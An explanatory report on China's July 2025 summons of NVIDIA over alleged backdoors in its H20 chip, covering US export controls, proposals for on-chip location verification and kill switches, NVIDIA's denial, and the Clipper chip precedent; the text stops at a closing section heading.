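# NVIDIA's rejection of kill switches and China's 2025 backdoor accusations over the H20 chip

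## The H20 chip and the proposals to build controls into AI chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data-security regulator, summoned the American chipmaker NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip that NVIDIA had made for the Chinese market. CTV News reported that the regulator was concerned that outsiders could track the chips and turn them off remotely. NVIDIA denied this the same day, and five days later it said that its chips do not have backdoors, kill switches or spyware and never should. The dispute stemmed from a proposal, then gaining support in Washington, to build functions into AI chips that would help governments check where the chips are.

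### A chip made to fit the export limits

NVIDIA's main products are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. AI developers use them to train models and to run the trained models for users (inference). Del Sozzo (2026) puts NVIDIA's share of GPU sales for data centres at over 90%.

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China. The first rule covered NVIDIA's A100 and H100. NVIDIA responded with two substitutes, the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Link speed was one of the 2022 rule's criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says BIS came to believe that such chips offered "nearly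 comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped link speed from the test.

The 2023 rule relies mainly on two numbers. Total processing performance is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, the lower of the rule's two tiers covers chips with a total processing performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The higher tier covers more powerful chips.

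The H20 falls just below both limits. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368 (296 × 8), 32 points below the first limit. Its density is 2.9, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), an early account of the chip, described NVIDIA as "perfectly straddling the line".

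| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, trillion 8-bit operations per second | 296 | 1,979 |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |

The computing power figures come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H100's memory figures come from NVIDIA, whose specifications also list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for that chip. That number assumes a technique for skipping zeros in the data, so 1,979 trillion is the fairer comparison with the H20.

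The H20 has about 15% of the H100's raw computing power, but it has more memory and can read from it faster. How well it performs therefore depends on the job. A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt, at a speed usually limited by computing power. It then writes the answer in pieces called tokens. The chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of this stage. Before mass production began, Patel and colleagues estimated that the H20 would run large language models over 20% faster than the H100. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* likewise gives figures of 20% more tokens per second at peak and 25% less delay between tokens when the chip serves few requests at a time. The H20 is weaker at training, which relies on the computing power that NVIDIA had cut.

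Critics of the sales based their case on this gap between the two kinds of work. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argued that inference, once secondary, had become central to improving AI models as well as running them, and called on BIS to block H20 shipments immediately.

### Blocked in April, promised again in July

On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would hold indefinitely. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice to investors, adds that the requirement covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Neither property counted under the 2023 thresholds. The government said the requirement addressed the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one.

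The reversal came in mid-July, when NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of the licences. NVIDIA said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the licence review began in late July, and a filing quoted by Capital Brief dates the licences themselves to August. When the CAC issued its summons, NVIDIA had therefore been assured of licences to sell the H20 in China but had not yet received them.

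### Why governments and researchers want controls in the chip

An export licence governs the sale of a chip, but it is much harder to know what happens to the chip afterwards. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that US controls depend on several abilities they do not provide: checking who uses a chip and for what after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and keeping restricted users from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. Diversion is the movement of exported chips to a place or user for which they were not authorised, including by smuggling. Older enforcement tools only partly fill these gaps. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China, and an exporter's liability depends largely on what it knew about the buyer.

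Some diversion certainly occurs. According to IFP, US prosecutors have brought criminal cases over attempts to smuggle H100 and H200 chips into China. In February 2026, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee that the government was stepping up efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). However, prosecutions are a poor guide to the scale of smuggling because they involve only the smugglers who were caught.

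The proposed remedy is to have the chip supply some of the missing evidence, an approach researchers call hardware-enabled governance. A governance feature is any function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) or its other software that helps someone check or enforce rules on where the chip is or how people use it. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into those that monitor computing, those that verify claims about it and those that enforce limits, and finds them at very different stages of development. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. A secure meter inside the chip that counts its calculations does not exist in usable form. One estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years before enough chips carry it.

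*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the more ambitious designs. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, and all data and instructions to and from the chip would pass through that processor. The second processor could confirm claims about the chip's work, such as a company's claim that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules, though this part is optional.

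Policymakers have mostly asked for much less. *The H20 Problem* urged BIS to encourage the industry to adopt geolocation for chips exported to high-risk places. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that officials explore location verification on advanced chips to ensure they were not in "countries of concern". The passage appears in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

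Location checks detect some kinds of diversion better than others. Even a rough position estimate would reveal that an H100 sold to a company in Malaysia had ended up in China. But a check that can only tell one country from another would not detect a company in Shanghai passing on a lawfully bought H20 for use in a military supercomputer across the city. The risk that the US government named in April 2025, diversion to a supercomputer in China, could easily take this second form.

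### Five functions that the dispute runs together

Public debate about the H20 mixed together tracking, kill switches and backdoors, but a chip can have any one of these without the others. The debate involved five distinct functions.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about its identity or state. In a typical design, the manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. A checker sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the checker confirms the signature with a matching public key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass the test by replaying an old answer.

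Timing the reply turns the same exchange into an estimate of location. This is ping-based location verification, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe with servers spread around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther from a server than

distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

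A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Slow networks make the chip seem farther away than it is, but its owner cannot alter the connection to make it seem much nearer. The weakness is that anyone who extracts the chip's key can have a device elsewhere answer in its place.

Limiting a chip's use means blocking certain work on it, such as training runs above a given size or any work without a current licence. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would write these rules, and their candidates range from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together.

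A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. Some limits on use can have a similar effect. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install a firmware update every three months or stop working. Whoever issues the updates could then disable a chip by withholding one, without sending a shutdown command, which for the owner amounts to a delayed kill switch. The researchers' design also includes a response to tampering that erases the chip's keys and can be configured to destroy the chip. They keep this response separate from the second processor so that no one can trigger it remotely, which means it is not a kill switch.

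A backdoor is a way to access or control a device that bypasses its normal security without the owner's knowledge or consent. A kill switch is a backdoor only if it is hidden, so a shutdown function that the seller discloses in the contract does not qualify. A backdoor also need not shut anything down and may only copy data.

| Function | Who controls it | Does the owner know and consent? | Can it stop the chip working? |
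|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting identity | The maker installs the key; the owner normally allows the check | Yes, if the maker discloses it | No |
| Estimating location | Whoever runs the servers, with a connection that the owner provides | Yes, if disclosed; otherwise it is covert tracking | No |
| Limiting use | Whoever sets the rules: owner, maker, regulator or several states | Normally knows; may have to accept the rules as a condition of sale | Yes, for work that breaks the rules |
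| Disabling from afar (kill switch) | Someone other than the owner | Possibly; it can be open or secret | Yes |
| Hidden access (backdoor) | Whoever built it in or discovered it | No | Sometimes, depending on what the access allows |

A chip of the kind that Scher and Thiergart describe might be sold to a data centre in Singapore whose owner has agreed to location checks. If a nearby server sends the chip a random number and gets a correctly signed reply four milliseconds later, the server's operator knows which chip replied and that it is within 400 kilometres of the server, which rules out China. The server cannot halt the chip or read its data, so the chip has neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. If the owner unplugs the network cable, the operator gets no reply, but the chip keeps calculating. Any consequence has to come from people, such as a seller who declines to supply more chips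 or an investigator at BIS.

Designers would have to decide separately to add a way to stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues describe one version, a chip that runs only if it can prove it is near a trusted landmark. Even if a chip shipped without such a rule, its owner might worry that a later firmware update would add one. Whether that worry is justified depends on who can sign updates and whether the owner can inspect or refuse them.

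Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in the US House in May 2025. The bill would have required location verification for exported advanced AI chips to detect smuggling, with the Commerce Department setting the standards. It had not advanced in Congress by 31 July, when the CAC summoned NVIDIA.

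## China's accusation and the case behind it

### What the regulator alleged

In a brief statement on 31 July 2025, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC said that serious security issues with NVIDIA's computing chips had recently come to light. It said that US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that experts in the US AI field had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The CAC said it had therefore summoned NVIDIA to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s sold in China and to submit supporting materials.

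The CAC never said that the H20 has a backdoor. A technology can be mature without being present in a particular chip, and asking a company to explain a risk doesn't establish that the risk is real. Some reports missed this distinction. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025), for example, says the CAC asserted that the H20 has a backdoor vulnerability because of tracking and shutdown technologies built into it. The English report from Xinhua, the official news agency, was more cautious. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) describes the security risks as "alleged", whereas the Reuters translation in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) uses "exposed".

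The claim about serious security issues is hard to check because the CAC did not describe the issues or say who found them. Its point about US lawmakers was correct. Foster, one of the two sponsors of the Chip Security Act, had outlined plans for location checks and for rules to stop chips from booting (starting up) if they were not properly licensed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The Trump administration was interested too. Five days after the summons, a senior official spoke of discussions about possible software or physical changes to chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

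The CAC did not name the "US AI experts" it cited, as Tang (2025) observed in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. The reference most likely came from the Reuters article of 5 May on Foster's plans. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into NVIDIA's products. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Ten days after the summons, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, also said Foster had called the technology mature. Its post, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), also cited a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the post, CNAS had found that NVIDIA and other leading companies already sold chips with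 many of the functions that on-chip governance would need.

If the CAC was relying on Foster, it overstated what he had said. His remarks about available technology concerned location. Preventing unlicensed chips from booting would be more complex, according to the same article, and Foster said only that it was time to start discussing with manufacturers how they might do it. A boot check is also different from remotely shutting down a running chip, although both could leave the owner with a chip that does not work.

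### What a summons means in Chinese law

A summons, or *yuetan* in Chinese, is a meeting at which a regulator questions a company and can tell it to fix problems. The CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs traces the power to summon companies to Articles 56, 44 and 64 of those laws respectively, as then numbered. Under each article, an authority that finds significant risks may summon the responsible organisation, which must then act to remove the risks. Chinese law does not normally treat the summons itself as an administrative penalty.

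These articles fit the case loosely, because they deal with companies that operate networks, process data or handle personal information, while NVIDIA sold a component to such companies. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law fits better, since it covers a company that fails to fix security defects in its products or to report them promptly. The authorities first order the company to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if harm results, they can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, which is at most about $70,000 and trivial for NVIDIA.

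A formal cybersecurity review was a far greater danger, because it can close part of the market. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Chinese regulators need approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission to start such a review on their own initiative. Geopolitechs noted at the time of the summons that officials had not mentioned a review of NVIDIA. Many summonses end quietly, as one for Walmart did in March, according to *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025), an analysis that drew on Chen's newsletter for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group.

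In its statement, the CAC set no public deadline, did not specify what evidence would satisfy it and did not promise to publish its conclusions. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported on 22 August that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had confirmed that China had asked about backdoors (德正, 2025). Huang said the company had made it very clear that the H20 has none.

### Official and state-media statements

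On 21 July, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned on the messaging app WeChat that foreign manufacturers might deliberately build backdoors into chips, devices or software and use them to switch on microphones or collect data. It suggested that people in key confidential positions use Chinese-developed chips and operating systems. The passages Geopolitechs quotes concern foreign products in general.

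On 1 August, the day after the summons, international media reported that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had attacked NVIDIA in a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" According to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* (2025), the commentary called on the company to produce "convincing security proofs". The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence* says the commentary warned of electric cars stopping in the middle of a motorway and equipment failing during remote surgery.

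The commentary never appeared in the printed newspaper. The China Media Project found that Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the commentary page, had written it for the newspaper's commentary account on WeChat, which also carried a video version. This affects how much official weight the text carries, because space in the printed paper is scarce and its formal commentaries, under the byline "a People's Daily commentator", convey the consensus of the leadership. Meng instead signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". The China Media Project reads the piece as an aggressive tactic designed to spread online, rather than a considered statement of the Party's position. Reuters mentioned the social media account, but many readers would have taken the piece for something more authoritative.

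Yuyuan Tantian's post of 10 August, the most technical of these texts, explained how someone could build a shutdown function into an H20. A circuit in the chip's power management module could cut the supply when a preset condition was met, such as 500 hours of use. The firmware that starts the chip could check the chip's location or authorisation and halt the startup if the check failed. Updates to CUDA, the NVIDIA programming platform that most AI developers use, could also carry instructions to activate a backdoor. The post quoted a security expert at Qianxin, a Chinese cybersecurity company, who said that a hardware backdoor would be fairly easy to add during production but expensive, and that a method involving software would be the most flexible. Yuyuan Tantian offered no examination of an H20 to show that NVIDIA had done any of this.

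On 13 August, Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about official advice against using the H20 and the concerns about vulnerabilities. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, replied that he was not familiar with the matter, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 13, 2025*.

### The trackers in the shipments

That same week Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips (*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, The Nation, Thailand, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge said officials tracked only selected shipments that were under investigation and at high risk of illegal diversion to China. Five people in the server supply chain also knew of trackers, usually hidden in the packaging of servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro. In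 one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Reuters could not establish how often investigators had used the method. NVIDIA said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it knew of no such government initiative.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, responded on 15 August with Zeng's *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (2025), a commentary accusing Washington of the "instincts of a surveillance empire". Reuters' *China calls US 'surveillance empire' over chip shipment trackers* (2025) confirms the date. Zeng presented the trackers, the Chip Security Act and the H20 summons as parts of one policy. He also used NVIDIA's own argument against the US government, quoting the company's chief security officer, David Reber, who had called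 kill switches "an open invitation for disaster".

The Reuters report supplied evidence, previously missing from the Chinese case, that US authorities had covertly tracked NVIDIA hardware. But the trackers were separate devices, some about the size of a smartphone, which sources said were put in boxes and servers. Nobody in the report described a tracking function in a chip. The tracked shipments were also ones that officials suspected were going to China illegally, while the CAC was asking about H20s that NVIDIA sold there lawfully.

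The use of trackers counts slightly against the accusation. If NVIDIA's chips had already been reporting their locations to the US government, investigators would have had less reason to hide devices in the packaging. In May, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. This evidence makes it unlikely that US enforcement officials had routine access to chip locations, but it does not rule out a secret capability. An intelligence agency might keep one from export investigators, and a prosecutor may prefer evidence from an ordinary tracker.

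### The accusation at its strongest

China's concern does not depend on the vague claim that security issues had come to light. A Chinese buyer could reason as follows:

1. Members of the US Congress openly want exported AI chips to carry tracking functions, and at least one also wants a means of stopping unlicensed chips from starting.
2. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so buyers cannot read the source code to see everything it does.
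3. NVIDIA has to obey US law, whatever its own preferences.
4. No practical test can prove that a complex chip has no hidden function.
5. A buyer therefore cannot rule out that an H20 contains a function for locating or disabling it, or that a later update will add one.

Events in 2025 gave the buyer good reason to worry about NVIDIA's dependence on Washington. In August, after reversals in US policy on H20 sales, NVIDIA and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China as a condition of their licences, according to Reuters' *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*. A government that can obtain those terms might also be able to get NVIDIA to change the firmware.

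A timer like the one Yuyuan Tantian imagined, set to 500 hours, would go undetected in any test shorter than about three weeks. Physical inspection could reveal more. One commenter on Schneier's security blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) suggested grinding down sample chips layer by layer to look for extra circuits. This might expose a hidden component, but not a function that existed only in firmware, or one that NVIDIA had not yet written.

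Much of this reasoning would apply to any closed chip from a foreign supplier, but the H20 is a special case for two reasons. US legislators had publicly proposed the features in question, and NVIDIA sold the H20 almost exclusively in China. As Yuyuan Tantian pointed out, a shutdown function in the H20 would therefore cause no collateral damage elsewhere.

The argument supports caution, and a government could reasonably use it to keep H20s out of military networks or to demand unusually strong assurances, but it does not show that any H20 had a backdoor. The proposals in Congress are particularly weak evidence of what NVIDIA had shipped, because legislators were trying to require functions that they themselves said were not yet in general use. NVIDIA was subject to US law, but that also proves little about these chips, because no US law then required tracking or shutdown functions.

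Chinese experts quoted by state media were careful on this point. In CTILS's *China shows zero tolerance for chip backdoor risks in Nvidia probe* (2025), a *China Daily* article, Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, said that NVIDIA would be digging its own grave "if" its chips had backdoor risks. Xiang Ligang, the head of a telecoms industry association, called tracking functions technically viable, but he too spoke of what would follow if NVIDIA used them. In the United States, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group was sceptical of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement lacked detail, according to a press quotation that another commenter posted on Schneier's blog.

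The case is more convincing as a warning about the future. Chen reported that, according to sources close to the CAC, the regulator worried that the United States might one day threaten China's security by disabling NVIDIA chips remotely, and it wanted to warn NVIDIA and other American chipmakers. This would explain why the CAC cited bills and expert opinion instead of a flaw in the chip. This explanation fits less well with the opening of the statement, in which the CAC presented the security issues as already discovered.

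### Trade bargaining or industrial policy?

Many observers doubted that security was the main motive, and some saw the summons as a move in the trade dispute. OODA Loop's *China Draws Red Lines on US Chip Tracking With Nvidia Meeting*, summarising a Bloomberg report, described Beijing as seeking leverage and a chance to win international support by opposing US tracking plans. Chen thought the summons was probably a political signal to a domestic audience and a reminder to Washington that China could walk away from a purchase. He expected H20 sales to remain strong.

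The evidence for this reading is mostly timing. US and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm on 29 July without making a final announcement on tariffs, and the CAC acted two days later. The H20 had been on sale in China since late 2023, apart from the interruption that began in April, so the regulator could have raised its concerns earlier. But US lawmakers did not propose tracking until that spring, and the administration did not endorse looking into it until July, which explains the timing equally well. Neither Chen nor The Asia Business Daily, which also pointed to the talks, identified a concession that Beijing wanted in return for dropping the matter.

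There is better evidence, some of it on the record, that Chinese officials wanted to help domestic chipmakers, above all Huawei. On 4 August, *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, interpreted the summons as a sign that China understood why Washington had allowed H20 sales again. It quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that America wanted to keep China using its fourth-best chip so that the Chinese would go on relying on American technology. It also quoted David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who wanted to deprive Huawei of a large share of the Chinese market. Alongside its security claims, Yuyuan Tantian also criticised the H20 as outdated and too inefficient for China's energy standards, complaints that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

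The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported a more direct link. According to Engadget's summary of the story, *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks "insulting", and the CAC joined the state planning agency and the industry ministry in pushing harder for domestic chips. Notebookcheck's account of the story dates the remarks to 15 July and says that within a week the CAC was telling companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering H20s. If so, the regulator was discouraging purchases before it made its accusation public. But it gave security as its reason in private too. Fudzilla's report on the same story quotes a source close to the regulators who called Lutnick's speech "one more reason" to promote Chinese chips, which suggests that the effort was already under way.

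China's later decisions also point to industrial policy. In 2026 the government authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, but it comes from the same company, subject to the same laws. Officials were also considering tying each order to a quota of domestic chips. A quota would guarantee sales for Chinese manufacturers but would not protect H200 owners from a hidden shutdown function.

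Even so, a government worried about backdoors might let an internet company accept the risk while keeping the chips out of government systems. Chinese authorities' advice in the summer of 2025 followed that pattern. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that they discouraged a range of companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The security and industrial motives are also hard to separate, because the more a country depends on a foreign supplier, the more damage a remote shutdown could do. Lutnick had said the sales were meant to create that dependence, which gave Chinese officials both an industrial and a security reason to resist them.

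## NVIDIA's case against kill switches and backdoors

NVIDIA answered the CAC on the day of the summons, saying its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (The Star, *Nvidia says no 'backdoors' in chips as China questions security*, 2025). It gave the same statement to the Associated Press, whose report ran in Fortune (2025), and repeated it on 1 August to *China Daily* for Ma's *Nvidia responds to security summoning* (2025).

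NVIDIA's denial was narrower than the accusation. The CAC had asked about tracking as well as remote shutdown. A chip that only reports its location arguably gives nobody access to it or control over it, so NVIDIA could truthfully have said the same about a chip with a location function.

### The post of 5 August

Five days later NVIDIA published a fuller reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. It also published a Chinese version, which his author page on the company's Chinese site, *David Reber Jr*, lists under a title that translates as "NVIDIA chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or monitoring software". According to the page, Reber had spent more than ten years in technology and security roles for the US government, experience that was more likely to impress US officials than Chinese ones.

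Reber wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". "Do not" is a factual claim about the company's products, and finding such a function in a chip or its firmware would disprove it. "Should not" is a principle about how companies should design chips and what governments should ask of them. Neither claim implies the other, since a company could oppose kill switches on principle and still ship one under a secret order, or ship none while thinking them a good idea.

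Reber offered only the company's word that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. He named "independent validation" as part of proper product security but cited no outside examination of the H20 or any other chip. He ended by saying that trustworthy systems will never contain such functions. That commits NVIDIA to opposing them, but the company would still have to comply if Congress passed a law requiring them.

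MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) described the post as an attempt to reassure Chinese regulators and the public, while a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* found it "pointedly directed at US lawmakers". The text supports the second reading more strongly. Reber never mentioned China, the CAC or the H20, and his only allusion to the summons was a remark that some people suspect kill switches already exist. He wrote mostly about American policy, which was then moving against NVIDIA. The White House was interested in chip tracking, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* mentions that the Justice Department had announced that week the arrest of two Chinese nationals accused of smuggling GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars.

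Chinese regulators wanted to know what was in the H20, so they needed NVIDIA's denial. American lawmakers had proposed legislation because they already assumed that NVIDIA's chips lacked the functions they were seeking, so only the company's objection in principle mattered to them. That objection may also have helped a little in Beijing, since a company that publicly opposes its own legislators is more believable than one that only issues denials.

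### The argument in steps

Reber did not set out his reasoning formally, but it comes down to this:

1. A control built into a chip is a single point of failure, meaning one component whose failure can bring down the whole system.
2. Hackers and hostile governments will find it and use it.
3. The owner cannot remove it, because it is part of the hardware.
4. Its mere existence destroys trust in US technology.
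5. So companies should never build such controls, and governments should never require them.

The first step rests on the security principle of "defence in depth", which means using several layers of safeguards so that no single weakness can compromise a system. A universal shutdown command would undo this protection, because anyone who obtained it would not need to defeat the other safeguards. To stress the possible harm, Reber listed uses of NVIDIA's GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. His list overstates the reach of the US proposals, which covered AI chips under export control and, according to Tom's Hardware, some high-end consumer GPUs, but probably not many of the machines he named.

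Reber does not weigh the benefits of a built-in control against its risks, saying only that governments have many other tools. His conclusion is therefore absolute, and it holds only if his premises are true of every kind of built-in control, including ones much milder than a kill switch.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the White House announced in April 1993. Blaze (2011), who was a young researcher at AT&T at the time, recounts the episode in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. AT&T had planned to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement that let the government decrypt the calls, and AT&T agreed to adopt it.

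The design relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Every Clipper chip had its own secret "unit key". The government split its copy between two agencies, the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?* A wiretap would then have worked as follows:

1. At the start of a call, the two chips agreed on a temporary session key to encrypt the conversation.
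2. Each chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum for detecting errors (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.
3. Investigators who intercepted the call used the family key to open the block and read the serial number.
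4. They gave that number to the two agencies, combined the two halves of the unit key and used it to recover the session key, which unlocked the call.

A receiving chip was designed not to decrypt anything until it had a valid block, so that users had to send one. But it did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not tell whether the block contained the real session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Blaze showed that a user could try blocks until one passed. The call would then be strongly encrypted, but the block would be useless to investigators.

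The flaw Blaze found let users shut the government out but gave outsiders no way to listen in. Some of NVIDIA's allies get this backwards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Reber's description, that malicious parties could "tamper with the software", is vague and also suggests an intruder. The episode is weak evidence that hackers will exploit a built-in control. It is better evidence that the people a control targets will find a way around it, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use one to catch smugglers. NIST (1994) responded to Blaze's finding by insisting that the design still met its basic objective and that private companies remained free not to use it.

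AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the Clipper system, and its phones cost more than $1,000 each. Kehl and colleagues report that two of the 320 public comments NIST received were positive. By March 1994, a CNN/*Time* poll found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip. Many critics did not trust the government to hold the keys. Blaze points out that encryption was becoming almost free in software, while Clipper required special hardware. He thinks the market would have rejected Clipper even if the government had solved the technical and trust problems.

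This history gives limited support to Reber's claim about trust. Buyers who disliked Clipper could use other encryption, often at lower cost. A company that wanted the most powerful AI chips in 2025 had far fewer alternatives to NVIDIA, so it might have accepted a feature it disliked, at least for a time.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Reber's other example is Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. The flaws let a malicious program use traces of that early work to read data it should not have been able to see. Reber recalled that governments and industry moved quickly and in unison to eliminate the risk.

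They did, but these were accidents that nobody had a reason to defend, so the case shows little about how governments regard access they have asked for. Reber also claimed that until recently everyone accepted the policy of fixing vulnerabilities rather than creating them. His own account of Clipper contradicts this, as does the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which Congress passed in 1994 to preserve the ability of US agencies to wiretap digital telephone networks.

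### Stronger evidence for the security premises

The best independent support for NVIDIA comes from *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), which Reber did not cite. In it, 15 computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze, assess demands that technology companies give police access to encrypted data. They describe several systems in which access built for the authorities became a weakness. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties wiretapped about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the lawful-interception interface of a Vodafone telephone switch. When the NSA tested switches that manufacturers had built to meet government wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one.

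These cases make it reasonable to expect that capable attackers would look for a kill switch in AI chips and might well find a way to use it. Saying they "will find" a way is still too strong, since Abelson and colleagues themselves write of a "small but troubling number" of exploited weaknesses. But if a kill switch could disable thousands of chips at once, a single failure could do great damage.

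Whether a control is a single point of failure depends on its design. It is one if a single key can sign a command that every NVIDIA chip obeys. Designers could instead divide the key among several organisations, keep the parts offline and make each command valid for only one serial number. Abelson and colleagues considered such precautions impractical for police access because investigators want data quickly. Speed matters less for chips, since disabling a smuggled one could wait days for several key holders to agree. Their warning that each added feature can interact with existing ones and create unforeseen flaws still applies in full, because a system with several key holders has more parts that can go wrong.

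Reber's third premise, that owners cannot remove the control, is true of a circuit but not of much software. This doesn't fully help supporters of controls, because a shutdown function that owners can delete won't stop smugglers, and Reber objects to any that owners can't delete. Location checks partly avoid this problem because investigators have a reason to ask where a chip went if it stops responding.

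The CAC's summons is some evidence for NVIDIA's argument about trust, since the regulator reacted to American proposals before any company had put them into practice. It also shows that refusing these features is not enough to prevent accusations, because China accused NVIDIA even though the company had not publicly committed to any of them.

### Is a location check another Clipper chip?

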